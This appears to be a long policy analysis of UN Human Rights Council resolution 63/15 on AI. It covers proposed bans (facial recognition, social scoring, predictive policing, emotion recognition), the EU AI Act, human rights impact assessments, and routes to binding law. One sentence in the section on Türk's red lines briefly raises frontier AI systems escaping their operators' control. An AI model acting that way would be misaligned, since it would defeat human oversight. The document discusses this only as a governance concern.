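| Oct. 2026 | Council resolution 63/15 | "Must be banned", in the ATS paraphrase |

If resolution 63/15 repeats the formula, it adds little to the standard but places it in a Council text about AI in general. A government could have argued that the July 2026 wording concerned only disinformation, but it can't say that about the October text. If the resolution instead tells states to prohibit such systems by law, the change is larger, because the Council would have endorsed the core of Bachelet's recommendation five years after she made it. The dispatch mentions no list of banned applications.

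### The argument for a ban and the objections

The case for prohibiting some uses of AI by law has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some uses of AI can never meet the tests of necessity and proportionality.
2. No safeguard can change that.
3. States must prohibit by law what nobody can do lawfully.
4. Therefore, states must prohibit those uses by law.

The claim that some uses always fail is hard to reconcile with tests that depend on circumstances. Scanning the faces in a crowd to catch a burglar fails, but the same scan might pass when the police are looking for someone with a bomb. Defenders of almost any technology can imagine an emergency that seems to justify it.

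Supporters of a ban can reply that states usually build camera networks as permanent schemes, not for one emergency, and that a court can judge such a scheme as a whole, as Dutch judges did with SyRI. Some uses also have an unlawful purpose. If a government lowers a woman's score because she criticised a minister and then refuses to sell her train tickets, no emergency makes punishing her criticism legitimate. Nobody may be punished merely for holding an opinion, so a system built to do that is unlawful regardless of proportionality. These arguments justify banning a few uses, but they are weaker as a case for banning tools that serve many purposes.

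The second premise, about safeguards, depends partly on engineering. If the error rate in the demonstration example fell from one in 1,000 faces to one in 100,000, the police would get about one false alarm for every five crowds of 20,000. A judge can also approve each search, and software can delete the faces that don't match.

But greater accuracy makes things worse for people who fear being correctly identified, such as a government critic who avoids demonstrations because the cameras might recognise her. Once a city has installed the cameras, a later government can also remove the safeguards on their use much faster than it could have built the network. Opponents of a ban can answer that governments could also loosen the rules on telephone records, yet many countries let the police obtain those records under supervision.

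Someone who accepts both premises may still see no need for a ban, because if a use already violates the Covenant on civil and political rights, another rule against it seems to add nothing. This objection is strong against the first half of the formula, in which the UN only asks states to avoid what human rights law already forbids.

This argument is much weaker against a national statute. A statute can stop a system before it harms anyone, while a court usually rules years after the harm. People who never learn that a camera scanned them cannot sue. A statute also binds private companies, which human rights treaties don't bind directly. An official with no training in proportionality can still check whether a product is on a list.

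A ban by type, however, also stops justified uses. Suppose a country's police request 200 live face scans a year, of which only ten are justified. If judges approve those ten and refuse nine in ten of the others, 19 unjustified scans still go ahead. A complete ban prevents all 29. Whether that is better depends on what the ten justified scans would have achieved, such as finding a kidnapped child, and on how reliable the judges are. Where judges approve almost everything the police request, a ban is much easier to justify, but the government is also less likely to adopt one.

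### Four disputed applications

The European Union has banned certain types of AI practices by law. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article originally listed eight practices, including harmful manipulation and the mass collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

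Four of the original eight prohibitions cover the applications that campaigners most often want to ban:

| Application | What Article 5 prohibits | What it does not prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Police use in publicly accessible places, outside three situations | Police use in those situations; searches of recorded images |
| Social scoring | Scores based on behaviour or personal traits that lead to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment | Scores for a specific lawful purpose, such as an ordinary credit check |
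| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Most forecasts about places; support for human assessments based on facts linked to a crime |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use by police, border guards and shops |

Other laws, such as data protection law, may still forbid practices that Article 5 does not. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's most intrusive surveillance may fall outside it.

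#### Live facial recognition

The leading judgment on facial recognition and protest is *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights issued on 4 July 2023. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then less than €300, for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration using such an object.

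Glukhin argued that the police had used facial recognition twice, first on the Telegram pictures and then on live images from the metro cameras. He could not prove it directly, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The Court accepted his account because the government did not deny it and nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly.

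The judges unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. They held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that a peaceful protest which endangered nobody fell far short of that standard. They did not declare the technology itself unlawful. They accepted that the police need modern methods to fight serious crime, but called for detailed rules and strong safeguards.

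Article 5 takes a similar approach to live scans. The police may use them to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the scan, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The police could scan for the bomber but not for the burglar, because ordinary burglary is not on the list.

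A live search for Glukhin would also be illegal under Article 5, since his offence is not among the listed serious crimes. But the article does not prohibit the first step, searching for his face in pictures already posted online. The Court objected to both steps, so in this case the proportionality test gave more protection than the ban would have.

Live facial recognition is therefore not "impossible to operate" lawfully, at least by the Court's standard. A government that follows the UN formula should stop scanning peaceful demonstrations for minor offenders but could keep the cameras for emergencies. Campaigners who want the cameras removed would have to argue that the network poses an undue risk even when nobody misuses it. The resolution would give them stronger text to quote if it covered surveillance as fully as the groups in ISHR's statement wanted.

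#### Social scoring

Social scoring is the easiest of the four to ban, partly because of how the EU defines it. Article 5 covers only scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Any such score already fails something close to the proportionality test. A bank may still use a customer's missed loan payments to decide on a new loan, but a city may not refuse a child a nursery place because the parents returned their library books late.

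This definition avoids banning useful scores, but it is much less simple than a ban by type because an official still has to decide whether two settings are related. In the benefits case, past undeclared income is clearly relevant to fraud, while a family's school records probably aren't. A system that uses both could be either banned or allowed.

#### Predictive policing

Police can try to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Forecasts about places can mislead, like a fraud model trained on past inspections, because police records partly reflect where officers patrolled before. But police can test these forecasts against crimes that victims report, and use them to improve street lighting as well as plan patrols. Safeguards could make some of these systems lawful.

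They help much less with predictions about individuals. The police might treat a young man as a likely criminal because of his age, address and relatives, even though he has done nothing to justify it. Better data would not solve this problem, so the argument for a ban is stronger here. The EU's ban is narrow, however, because it applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force could try to avoid it by adding one relevant fact, such as a previous conviction.

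#### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition is one of the clearest candidates for a ban under the UN formula because it often doesn't work, and so may fail the necessity test. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions in 2019 and found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and make the face without feeling the emotion. If a camera cannot detect whether an asylum seeker is lying, it cannot be necessary for finding liars at the border.

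Emotion recognition might become more accurate, for example by analysing voice and heart rate as well as the face. The objection to it would then be one of principle. A state that could reliably detect what people feel would come close to reading their thoughts, and the right to freedom of thought allows no exceptions.

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse it. An asylum seeker at a border has even less choice than an employee, but the ban, in Article 5, does not cover her. The Act classes most such uses as high-risk and allows them if they meet safety and transparency rules. A legislature drawing up its own list of bans would have good reason to include emotion recognition by police and border guards.

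### Who decides that an application fails

The UN formula does not specify who decides whether a system cannot be operated lawfully or poses an undue risk. In practice each government judges its own systems first, and a ministry that has just paid for a camera network has little reason to conclude that the network fails either test. Governments that accept the formula can still disagree about whether the same product meets it.

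In the EU, the European Commission has issued guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act, national authorities can investigate and impose fines, and courts make the final ruling. Regulators and courts, rather than the authority that wants to use a system, therefore decide whether it is allowed, but only after somebody has noticed a possible violation.

Courts are independent but slow. Glukhin waited almost four years for his judgment, and by then Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court could still rule because the events had taken place earlier, but it had no practical way to change how Moscow used its cameras. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant on civil and political rights can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted the procedure, which neither the United States nor China has done.

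Deciding whether an AI system fails to respect human rights takes both technical and legal knowledge. Engineers can measure how often a facial recognition system misidentifies women or people with dark skin, but they cannot settle whether that error rate is acceptable for finding a kidnapped child or for checking train tickets. A judge can assess that, but only with reliable information about the system, which the Dutch judges lacked in the SyRI case. If a supplier or an authority keeps the evidence secret, a ban on systems that cannot comply with human rights may have no effect, because nobody outside can show that a particular system cannot comply.

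### Türk's red lines

High Commissioner Volker Türk wanted stricter limits than the Council's formula provides. On 7 September 2026, he called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to establish independent verification of AI safety. According to Arete News, he addressed the governments that host AI companies and those involved in their supply chains, presumably including countries that make advanced chips. He also said he would write to AI companies in the following days to urge them to take immediate steps within their control to reduce the risks.

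The UN rights chief was concerned partly about the concentration of power. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. His most severe warning is in the headline of Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026).

The UN formula is poorly suited to that kind of danger. Most people who use a powerful general-purpose model use it lawfully, so it is not impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. The words "undue risks" might cover the danger, but the formula concerns use, and a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it. A red line against it would have to apply during development, for example by forbidding companies from training or keeping a system that outside testers have found able to escape its operators'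 control.

Independent verification would also help with more ordinary cases. Inspectors with access to a facial recognition system could check its error rates without relying on the supplier or the police. They could also check a company's safety claims about a frontier model before its release. Governments would still have to agree on what the inspectors may see, who pays them and what happens when a system fails. Companies could object that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

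The Council appears to have adopted neither of the measures Türk wanted in its October resolution, since the ATS dispatch mentions no agreed red lines or inspectors. It is not known whether any AI company answered his letters or changed its practices because of them.

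## Weighing human rights when states write AI laws

Most AI laws allow systems on certain conditions. According to Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, resolution 63/15 calls on states to consider AI's effects on human rights when they set those conditions, and to take appropriate measures against the harm. The ATS dispatch on La Télé mentions both legislation and regulation, so the request would also apply to ministries that issue rules under existing statutes.

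The UN Human Rights Council stressed respect for human rights in "regulatory frameworks and legislation" in the preamble of its 2021 resolution on digital technologies. In 2026 it made this a request to states.

The word "consider" sets a low standard, because a parliament can consider a right and then override it. In the United Kingdom, a minister who introduces a bill must tell Parliament whether it is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. In March 2023, Home Secretary Suella Braverman could not state that the Illegal Migration Bill was compatible. Parliament passed it four months later despite this warning. A government that did the same with an AI law could still claim to have considered human rights.

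### National contexts and capacities

Shany adds that governance measures should take account of different national contexts and capacities. Whether this weakens the request depends mostly on how "contexts" is interpreted. Outsiders can roughly check a country's capacities, meaning its money, staff and expertise, but "contexts" could also cover culture, politics or security, and no international body can tell a government that it has misjudged its own context.

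Governments faced a similar problem at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. They agreed to bear national and regional differences in mind, but added that every state must protect all human rights whatever its political, economic and cultural system. Shany's summary of resolution 63/15 mentions no such requirement.

Governments also disagree about how far human rights should guide AI policy. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. A state that prefers to discuss access to technology could cite its national context as a reason to put rights aside.

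But a short statement that leaves out human rights is weak evidence of hostility to them. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, and six of the eight core group members behind resolution 63/15 belong to the Group of 77.

The wording also supports a narrower reading. In Shany's summary, the allowance applies to governance measures and not to the request to consider human rights. On this reading, a state could choose how to examine a bill but not whether to. A small country could, for example, use a short checklist for most bills and rely on another regulator's test results. In any case, a resolution cannot reduce a state's duties under the Covenants.

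The narrower reading is legally stronger. The allowance still has a political drawback, because it gives a diplomat a ready answer when another government asks why a surveillance law passed without any study.

### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process that covers everything an organisation does. In its 2025 report to the Council, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights describes four steps for businesses that buy and use AI:

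1. Identify the harm. The business lists the AI systems that it and its business partners use, works out whom each could harm, and consults those people.
2. Act on it. The business gives most attention to severe harm, judged by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.
3. Track the results, using indicators and complaints.
4. Communicate with the people affected and with the public.

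The work starts again when the business adopts a new system or its circumstances change.

A human rights impact assessment examines one law, project or system. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, divides the work into five phases in its 2020 guidance on digital projects. The assessors decide what to cover, collect data about the project and its setting, analyse the effects on each right, plan how to prevent or remedy any harm, and report and evaluate. They consult affected people throughout. An organisation may carry out many assessments as part of its due diligence.

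In a technical risk assessment, engineers define what a system should do and list the ways it could fail or be attacked. They test how likely and how serious each failure is, compare the results with a limit they have set, fix the worst faults and test again.

A system can pass all these tests and still violate rights. For example, software might predict very accurately which job applicants will take parental leave. An employer who used it to reject those applicants would be discriminating, and greater accuracy would lead the employer to reject more of them.

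### The Working Group's report on buying and using AI

The Working Group, a panel of five independent experts, based its report on more than 75 written submissions as well as interviews and consultations. It focused on AI built for specific tasks.

It identified public purchasing as a good opportunity to prevent harm, but found that officials were poorly placed to use it. Only a few large companies develop AI, so public authorities have little choice of supplier and may become dependent on one. Their staff often lack the technical knowledge and time to question suppliers' claims, and many know little about human rights law. Chile has tried to help by issuing standard tender documents, which include requests for statistical measures of fairness, analyses of bias and extra data protection.

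The experts also found that governments mostly examined the harm from their AI systems after it happened. In Nigeria, an automated register for COVID-19 cash payments used criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, which may have excluded some of the poorest people. A ministry could have noticed this before launch by counting how many poor households had neither.

The Working Group recommended that states conduct due diligence throughout an AI system's life, register the systems in use, and notify people before deploying AI that affects their rights. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on businesses and authorities instead of the people harmed. It called for specific limits and safeguards in areas including migration and border control.

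The report's examples of good practice are less convincing than its account of the problems. It says that the clothing company H&M uses a checklist for all its AI projects and that IBM consulted people when testing hiring tools. Both accounts come from submissions, and the report gives no figures for how many people the checklist or the consultations protected.

### HUDERIA and Article 27

Two European procedures give more detailed instructions for assessing AI systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, developed HUDERIA to assess their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024.

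HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors first study the system's purpose, setting and technology to decide whether it needs closer examination. Next, they identify and consult the people it could affect. They then rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, they write a plan to prevent or reduce the harm and provide remedies. They repeat the assessment as the system or its setting changes.

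Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt. The user must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups this may affect, and what could harm them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

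| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Binding EU law |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights |
| Timing | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates |
| Affected people | Consultation is one of the four parts | No duty to consult them |
| Outside control | None of its own | User must notify a supervisory authority |
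| Date | Adopted in November 2024 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it and other rules on high-risk systems.

A user must send the results of its assessment to the authority but need not wait for approval. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the user must abandon the system. The Working Group complained that the Act sets no clear red lines even after an assessment, which is too sweeping because Article 5 prohibits some practices outright.

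Both procedures assess AI systems rather than bills, so neither fully meets the Council's request to lawmakers. A legislature can adapt the procedures' questions, but it often has to ask them before anyone has chosen a product to test.

### An invented example: screening visa applications

In this invented case, a bill allows an automated tool to screen a country's 1 million annual visa applications, 1 percent of which are fraudulent. The tool catches 90 percent of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

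| Applications | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 85 percent of the people the tool flags are innocent. Its supplier can still truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, because the tool classifies 949,500 applications correctly. Honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud does. For half of those flagged to be guilty, the tool would have to flag only about 0.9 percent of honest applicants.

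Human rights law gives foreigners no general right to enter a country. But the UN committee that monitors the Covenant on civil and political rights has said the Covenant can protect them when they seek entry, for example against discrimination or when a decision affects their family life. An assessment of the bill would therefore still have many issues to examine.

The average error rate may hide discrimination. Suppose 200,000 of the honest applicants come from one group of countries, and the tool wrongly flags 30,000 of them, or 15 percent. It wrongly flags 19,500 of the other 790,000, or about 2.5 percent. Honest applicants from the first group are about six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The ministry would need reasonable and objective grounds for this difference.

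The assessors should also ask whether the tool can produce reasons that an applicant can act on, such as a failure to match a bank statement to an account, and whether the bill requires officials to share those reasons.

Appeals would help only the people who filed them. If the tool's flags led directly to refusals and one in ten wrongly refused applicants appealed, an appeal body that made no errors would correct 4,950 mistakes and leave 44,550 in place. Applicants abroad may not know the language or be able to pay a lawyer, and a student who wins after term has started may already have lost her university place.

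Considering alternatives could change the bill most. Officers could review every flagged file before anyone was refused. At 20 minutes a file, this would take 19,500 hours a year, or about 12 full-time officers. That is a small number for a country that handles a million applications, so automatic refusal would probably fail the necessity test. The officers would need to look at the evidence themselves, since people tend to trust computer warnings.

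They could also check documents with the bank or university that issued them. If this check had the same error rates as the tool but made its mistakes independently, 8,100 fraudulent and 2,475 honest applicants would remain under suspicion. The share of suspects who are innocent would fall from 85 to about 23 percent, but 1,900 fraudulent applications would get through instead of 1,000. Whether sparing 47,025 honest people is worth 900 more cases of fraud is a political and legal judgment, and a parliament that has these figures can make it openly.

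Canada's immigration department uses a milder design. Its software can find that a routine visitor visa application meets the eligibility requirements, but it cannot refuse one, and officers decide the rest. A false flag therefore delays an application instead of causing a refusal. The delay could still be discriminatory if it mainly affected certain nationalities.

In the EU, such a visa tool would count as high-risk, and the authority would need to carry out an Article 27 assessment. The public might learn little from it, because migration authorities register in a closed section of an EU database and may leave out the summary of findings that other public authorities must enter.

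### Do assessments change decisions?

There is little evidence on AI assessments, partly because authorities publish few of them, and much of what exists concerns narrower studies of privacy or bias. It suggests that an assessment has the most effect when someone outside the project can reject it.

South Wales Police wrote a data protection impact assessment before using live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal for England and Wales found the assessment inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the scans did not violate the right to private life. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. It stopped the scans, had the National Physical Laboratory test the software, and resumed in 2023. The original assessment had little effect, but the judges could enforce the duty to assess.

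The same month, Britain's Home Office stopped using a tool that had sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality, since 2015. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, had sued, but the court had not yet ruled. The department's internal checks had not ended the tool's use in those five years.

Regulators can act faster than courts. The Working Group reports that in 2022 Denmark's data protection authority suspended the use of Chromebooks and Google software in Helsingør's schools because the municipality had not dealt with the risk of personal data going to Google. The authority had earlier ordered the municipality to assess the risks and was not satisfied with the result.

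A duty can achieve very little if it is weakly enforced. The Working Group cites New York City's law on independent bias audits of hiring software as a practice that others could extend to AI in general. But Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers in a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers can largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

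The people inside an organisation also affect how much weight it gives to rights. In 2008 the American legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments with the same legal duty to assess privacy risks. Privacy had much more influence at the Department of Homeland Security, which had an expert privacy officer with some independence, than at the State Department.

For the visa bill, timing would matter as much as independence. Once the ministry signs a contract, it may have to pay for the tool even if the assessment is damning. Parliament could require the assessment before signature, let an independent regulator block the purchase, and make the ministry publish error rates by nationality every year. It could also limit the permission to screen applications to three years, so the ministry would have to defend the tool's actual results to get it renewed.

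## Whether the resolution points toward binding law

Resolution 63/15 is soft law, the term lawyers use for texts that set standards without creating legal duties. Some soft law later becomes binding. Governments can write its standards into a treaty, or courts can interpret existing treaties to include them. The standards can also become customary law if states widely follow them and believe they are legally required to.

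### By treaty

On 18 December 1992 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against enforced disappearance. In an enforced disappearance, state agents or people acting with the state's support detain someone and then deny it or hide the person's fate. In 2001 the Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, set up a group of governments to draft a binding text. The Council approved the text in June 2006, at its first session, and the Assembly adopted it as a convention that December. The convention took effect on 23 December 2010, 18 years after the declaration. Every party must make enforced disappearance a crime and cannot justify it even in wartime.

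Supporters of that convention had advantages that supporters of an AI treaty lack. Enforced disappearance is a single kind of act, and hardly any government defends it in public. UN experts had been collecting cases since 1980, and associations of victims' families had campaigned for a treaty for more than 20 years. AI's harms range from biased hiring to mass surveillance, and many of the systems involved also have lawful and profitable uses.

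The Council's talks on a business and human rights treaty are a closer comparison, because an AI treaty would also have to deal with powerful companies. In June 2014, three years after endorsing the Guiding Principles, the Council set up a working group to draft binding rules. Ecuador and South Africa led the proposal, which passed by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU country on the Council voted against. The group had held 11 sessions by October 2025 without agreeing on a text.

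Support from 20 of the 47 members was therefore enough to start negotiations but not to finish them. Even a finished treaty would achieve little if the countries where the largest companies are based refused to ratify it. National and EU law have moved faster. France required its largest companies to carry out human rights due diligence in 2017, and the EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, though it later reduced the number of companies covered.

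Resolution 63/15 gives treaty supporters a list of principles to build on. The Council's June 2027 discussion and the OHCHR report would also be natural occasions to propose treaty negotiations. But the Council did not order a draft treaty, and Bangladesh had ruled out new mechanisms before negotiations on the resolution began.

Adoption without a vote is poor evidence that governments would accept a treaty. The General Assembly adopted both the declaration and the convention on disappearances without a vote, yet fewer than half of the UN's members have ratified the convention. China, India, Russia and the United States are among those that have not.

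### By custom

A customary rule binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject, although a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming may be exempt.

In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons of 8 July 1996, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained how resolutions can help to prove such a rule. Opponents of these weapons had cited a long series of General Assembly resolutions that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The Court said that such resolutions, "even if they are not binding, may sometimes have normative value". Whether a resolution is evidence of a rule depends on its content and the conditions in which it was adopted. A series of resolutions can also show how belief in a legal duty developed.

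The nuclear resolutions did not pass this test. The first, in 1961, received 55 votes in favour, 20 against and 26 abstentions, and later ones also met substantial opposition. Meanwhile, the nuclear powers and their allies continued to rely on the threat of using nuclear weapons. The Court found no customary rule that specifically banned their use.

The Court reached a different conclusion about colonial rule in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. It held that a 1960 General Assembly resolution on independence for colonies had declared a customary right to self-determination. No state voted against that resolution, though nine abstained. What states did afterward was consistent with it, as 28 more territories became independent during the 1960s.

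In resolution 63/15, the best evidence of custom is the paragraph reaffirming that international law applies to AI, but it adds no new rule.

A customary ban on certain AI applications would be new, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Supporters could cite the repeated UN wording against systems that nobody can operate lawfully. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*, the Council went further in a resolution on the media, stressing that such applications should be neither developed nor used. But operating these systems is already unlawful, so a customary ban would add something only if it also covered systems that might be lawful but pose "undue risks". For those, the UN wording is a request, which does not show that governments believe the law already requires what they are asking for.

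State practice is also a problem for a ban, because many governments use live facial recognition and predictive policing. Supporters of a ban have a good reply in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), where the Court held that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule instead of weakening it. A government that scores its critics but describes the program as an ordinary credit check arguably confirms that social scoring is wrong. But police forces that scan crowds usually defend the scans openly as lawful policing, so their conduct supports at most a rule that such scans need safeguards.

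The Council's adoption of the resolution without a vote is some evidence of movement toward binding law, since the Court considers how a body adopted its resolution. It is weaker evidence than adoption without a vote in the much larger Assembly would be. The Court also said in 1969 that state practice must include that of the states whose interests a rule especially affects. For AI, these surely include the United States, which was not entitled to vote on the resolution. Any disassociation or reservation in the meeting record would weaken the evidence further.

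### By interpretation

The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment gained legal weight without a new global treaty. The Council recognised it on 8 October 2021 by 43 votes to 0, with China, India, Japan and Russia abstaining. The General Assembly did the same on 28 July 2022 by 161 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour but said the resolution did not change international law.

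In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded that the right to a healthy environment is inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights. The judges reasoned that people need a healthy environment to enjoy their rights to life, health and an adequate standard of living, so a state can hardly guarantee those rights without protecting the environment. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the treaties the Court was interpreting are. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Court recognised a separate right or only a condition for the others.

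This happened less than four years after the Council's resolution, but the right was much older. The African human rights charter included a version of it in 1981, and more than 100 countries had put it into their constitutions or laws. Far less national law supports rights concerning AI.

A court could still reason about AI in the same way. Suppose a judge sentences a man to a longer prison term because software rates him as dangerous, and he cannot challenge the rating because the supplier keeps its method secret. The judges on appeal could conclude that the right to a fair trial includes a right to an explanation, and cite resolution 63/15, whose preamble lists explainability. They could also reach that conclusion without the resolution, much as the Dutch judges in the SyRI case relied on the right to private life.

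A court may use resolution 63/15 as an aid to interpretation, but it does not have to adopt this reading. In a 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice said that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission may help to interpret the whaling treaty if members adopt them by consensus or unanimously. The Court did not treat resolutions that lacked the support of all the treaty's parties, including Japan, as the parties' agreement on its meaning. Each Covenant has more than 170 parties, but only 47 states sit on the Council. An Assembly resolution adopted without a vote would be stronger evidence of what the parties accept.

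Interpretation is the most likely of these routes because it requires the least new agreement among governments. The UN committees that monitor the Covenants can explain in general comments how a right applies to AI. The Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change in March 2023. But the treaties would affect companies only through national law, however courts interpret them.

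### Shany's case for an AI bill of human rights

In his article for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany takes resolution 63/15 as a sign that states are increasingly interested in more specific standards. He had set out his own proposal in November 2025 in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, where he argued that most international texts on AI are either too general or too technical. An official who reads that AI must be fair, for example, doesn't learn which differences in error rates need a justification. A technical standard may specify how to measure those differences without mentioning rights. Shany wants rules between these two levels.

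He also warns against leaving the task to courts and expert committees. If they keep stretching old rights to cover new problems, they may overload rules that governments wrote for other purposes. Human rights bodies depend heavily on complaints from individual victims, but harm from AI is often spread across many people who never learn of it. For example, a woman whose job application was filtered out by a program may think that another candidate was better.

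His bill would contain seven rights, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany publishes white paper* lists. Most have some counterpart in resolution 63/15:

| Proposed right | Closest point in the resolution, as Shany summarises it |
|---|---|
| Access to safe and reliable AI | Technology transfer and access to open models |
| Protection from mass data capture and surveillance | Privacy, as a right at risk |
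| Freedom from bias and unfairness | Non-discrimination, including in profiling |
| Transparency and explanations | Both named as principles |
| Protection from manipulation | None |
| Human decisions and human contact | Human agency and meaningful oversight, but nothing on human contact |
| Accountability and remedy | Both named as principles |

The Council mentions most of these ideas as risks to consider or principles to promote. Shany's bill would turn them into rights a person could claim. A city that promotes transparency might publish a leaflet about its housing software, but under a right to an explanation it would have to tell a rejected applicant why she ranked low.

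Shany recommends starting with soft law, so he doesn't object to the resolution merely because it is non-binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a precedent for this approach. Governments took 18 years to turn it into the two Covenants and another ten to bring them into force, but the Declaration was influential long before that.

Shany argues that even a non-binding bill could still help, because some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies and tend not to offer independent complaints procedures. Detailed rights would show willing companies what to do and give critics something specific to demand from the others.

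Shany acknowledges that many human rights advocates fear "rights inflation", in which a growing number of rights makes each one easier to ignore. This objection applies most strongly to access to AI, one of his seven rights. A patient needs an accurate diagnosis, whether or not software helps to make it. Shany links such claims to the existing rights to health and to the benefits of science, which makes them more plausible but also raises the question of why a separate right is necessary.

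### The case for applying existing law

Human rights treaties protect people's interests whatever technology threatens them. The Covenant on civil and political rights protects privacy without mentioning cameras, phones or databases. The Dutch court that struck down the SyRI legislation and the European judges who ruled for Glukhin did not need an AI treaty. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied principles from 2011 to the purchase and use of AI. On this view, people harmed by AI mainly lack access to evidence, regulators with enough staff and courts that act quickly, and another list of rights would not provide these.

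A new text could even weaken their position. If governments negotiated a list of forbidden practices and left out emotion recognition at borders, a border agency could argue that they had chosen to allow it. Calling a right new suggests it did not exist before. A ministry that refused to explain its decisions in 2024 could then claim it had owed nobody an explanation. Shany mentions the legal and political risks of admitting such gaps as another reason for caution.

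Drafters can reduce the first danger with a clause that preserves existing protections. A detailed treaty can also apply old rights to a new setting without replacing them. For example, the 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Shany cites, explains in detail what equality and other existing rights require for people with disabilities.

The case for relying on existing law is convincing for governments' own use of AI, because courts that have the facts can settle most disputes by applying the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The case is weaker for private companies' use of AI, and for people in Asia, which has no regional human rights court. But a soft-law bill would not give people an enforceable claim in those situations either. They would need national legislation, or a treaty that obliged states to pass it.

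### Opposition to global rules, and the demand for access

The United States has been the most outspoken opponent of international control. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

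Serious arguments support this position. AI changes faster than governments can negotiate. Amending a bad treaty may take decades, while a national parliament can correct a bad law within months, and voters can remove that parliament. In UN negotiations, governments that censor their citizens have the same vote as those that don't, and could push for rules that make censorship look legitimate.

These arguments are strongest against a global regulator that licenses models, and much weaker against applying a treaty the United States has already ratified. A country can reject a global regulator and still accept that its police must respect the right to privacy when they use facial recognition.

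In late November 2026, a much more modest text split the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. After objections from the United States and the EU, it passed with 79 votes in favor, fewer than the 57 votes against and 47 abstentions combined, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

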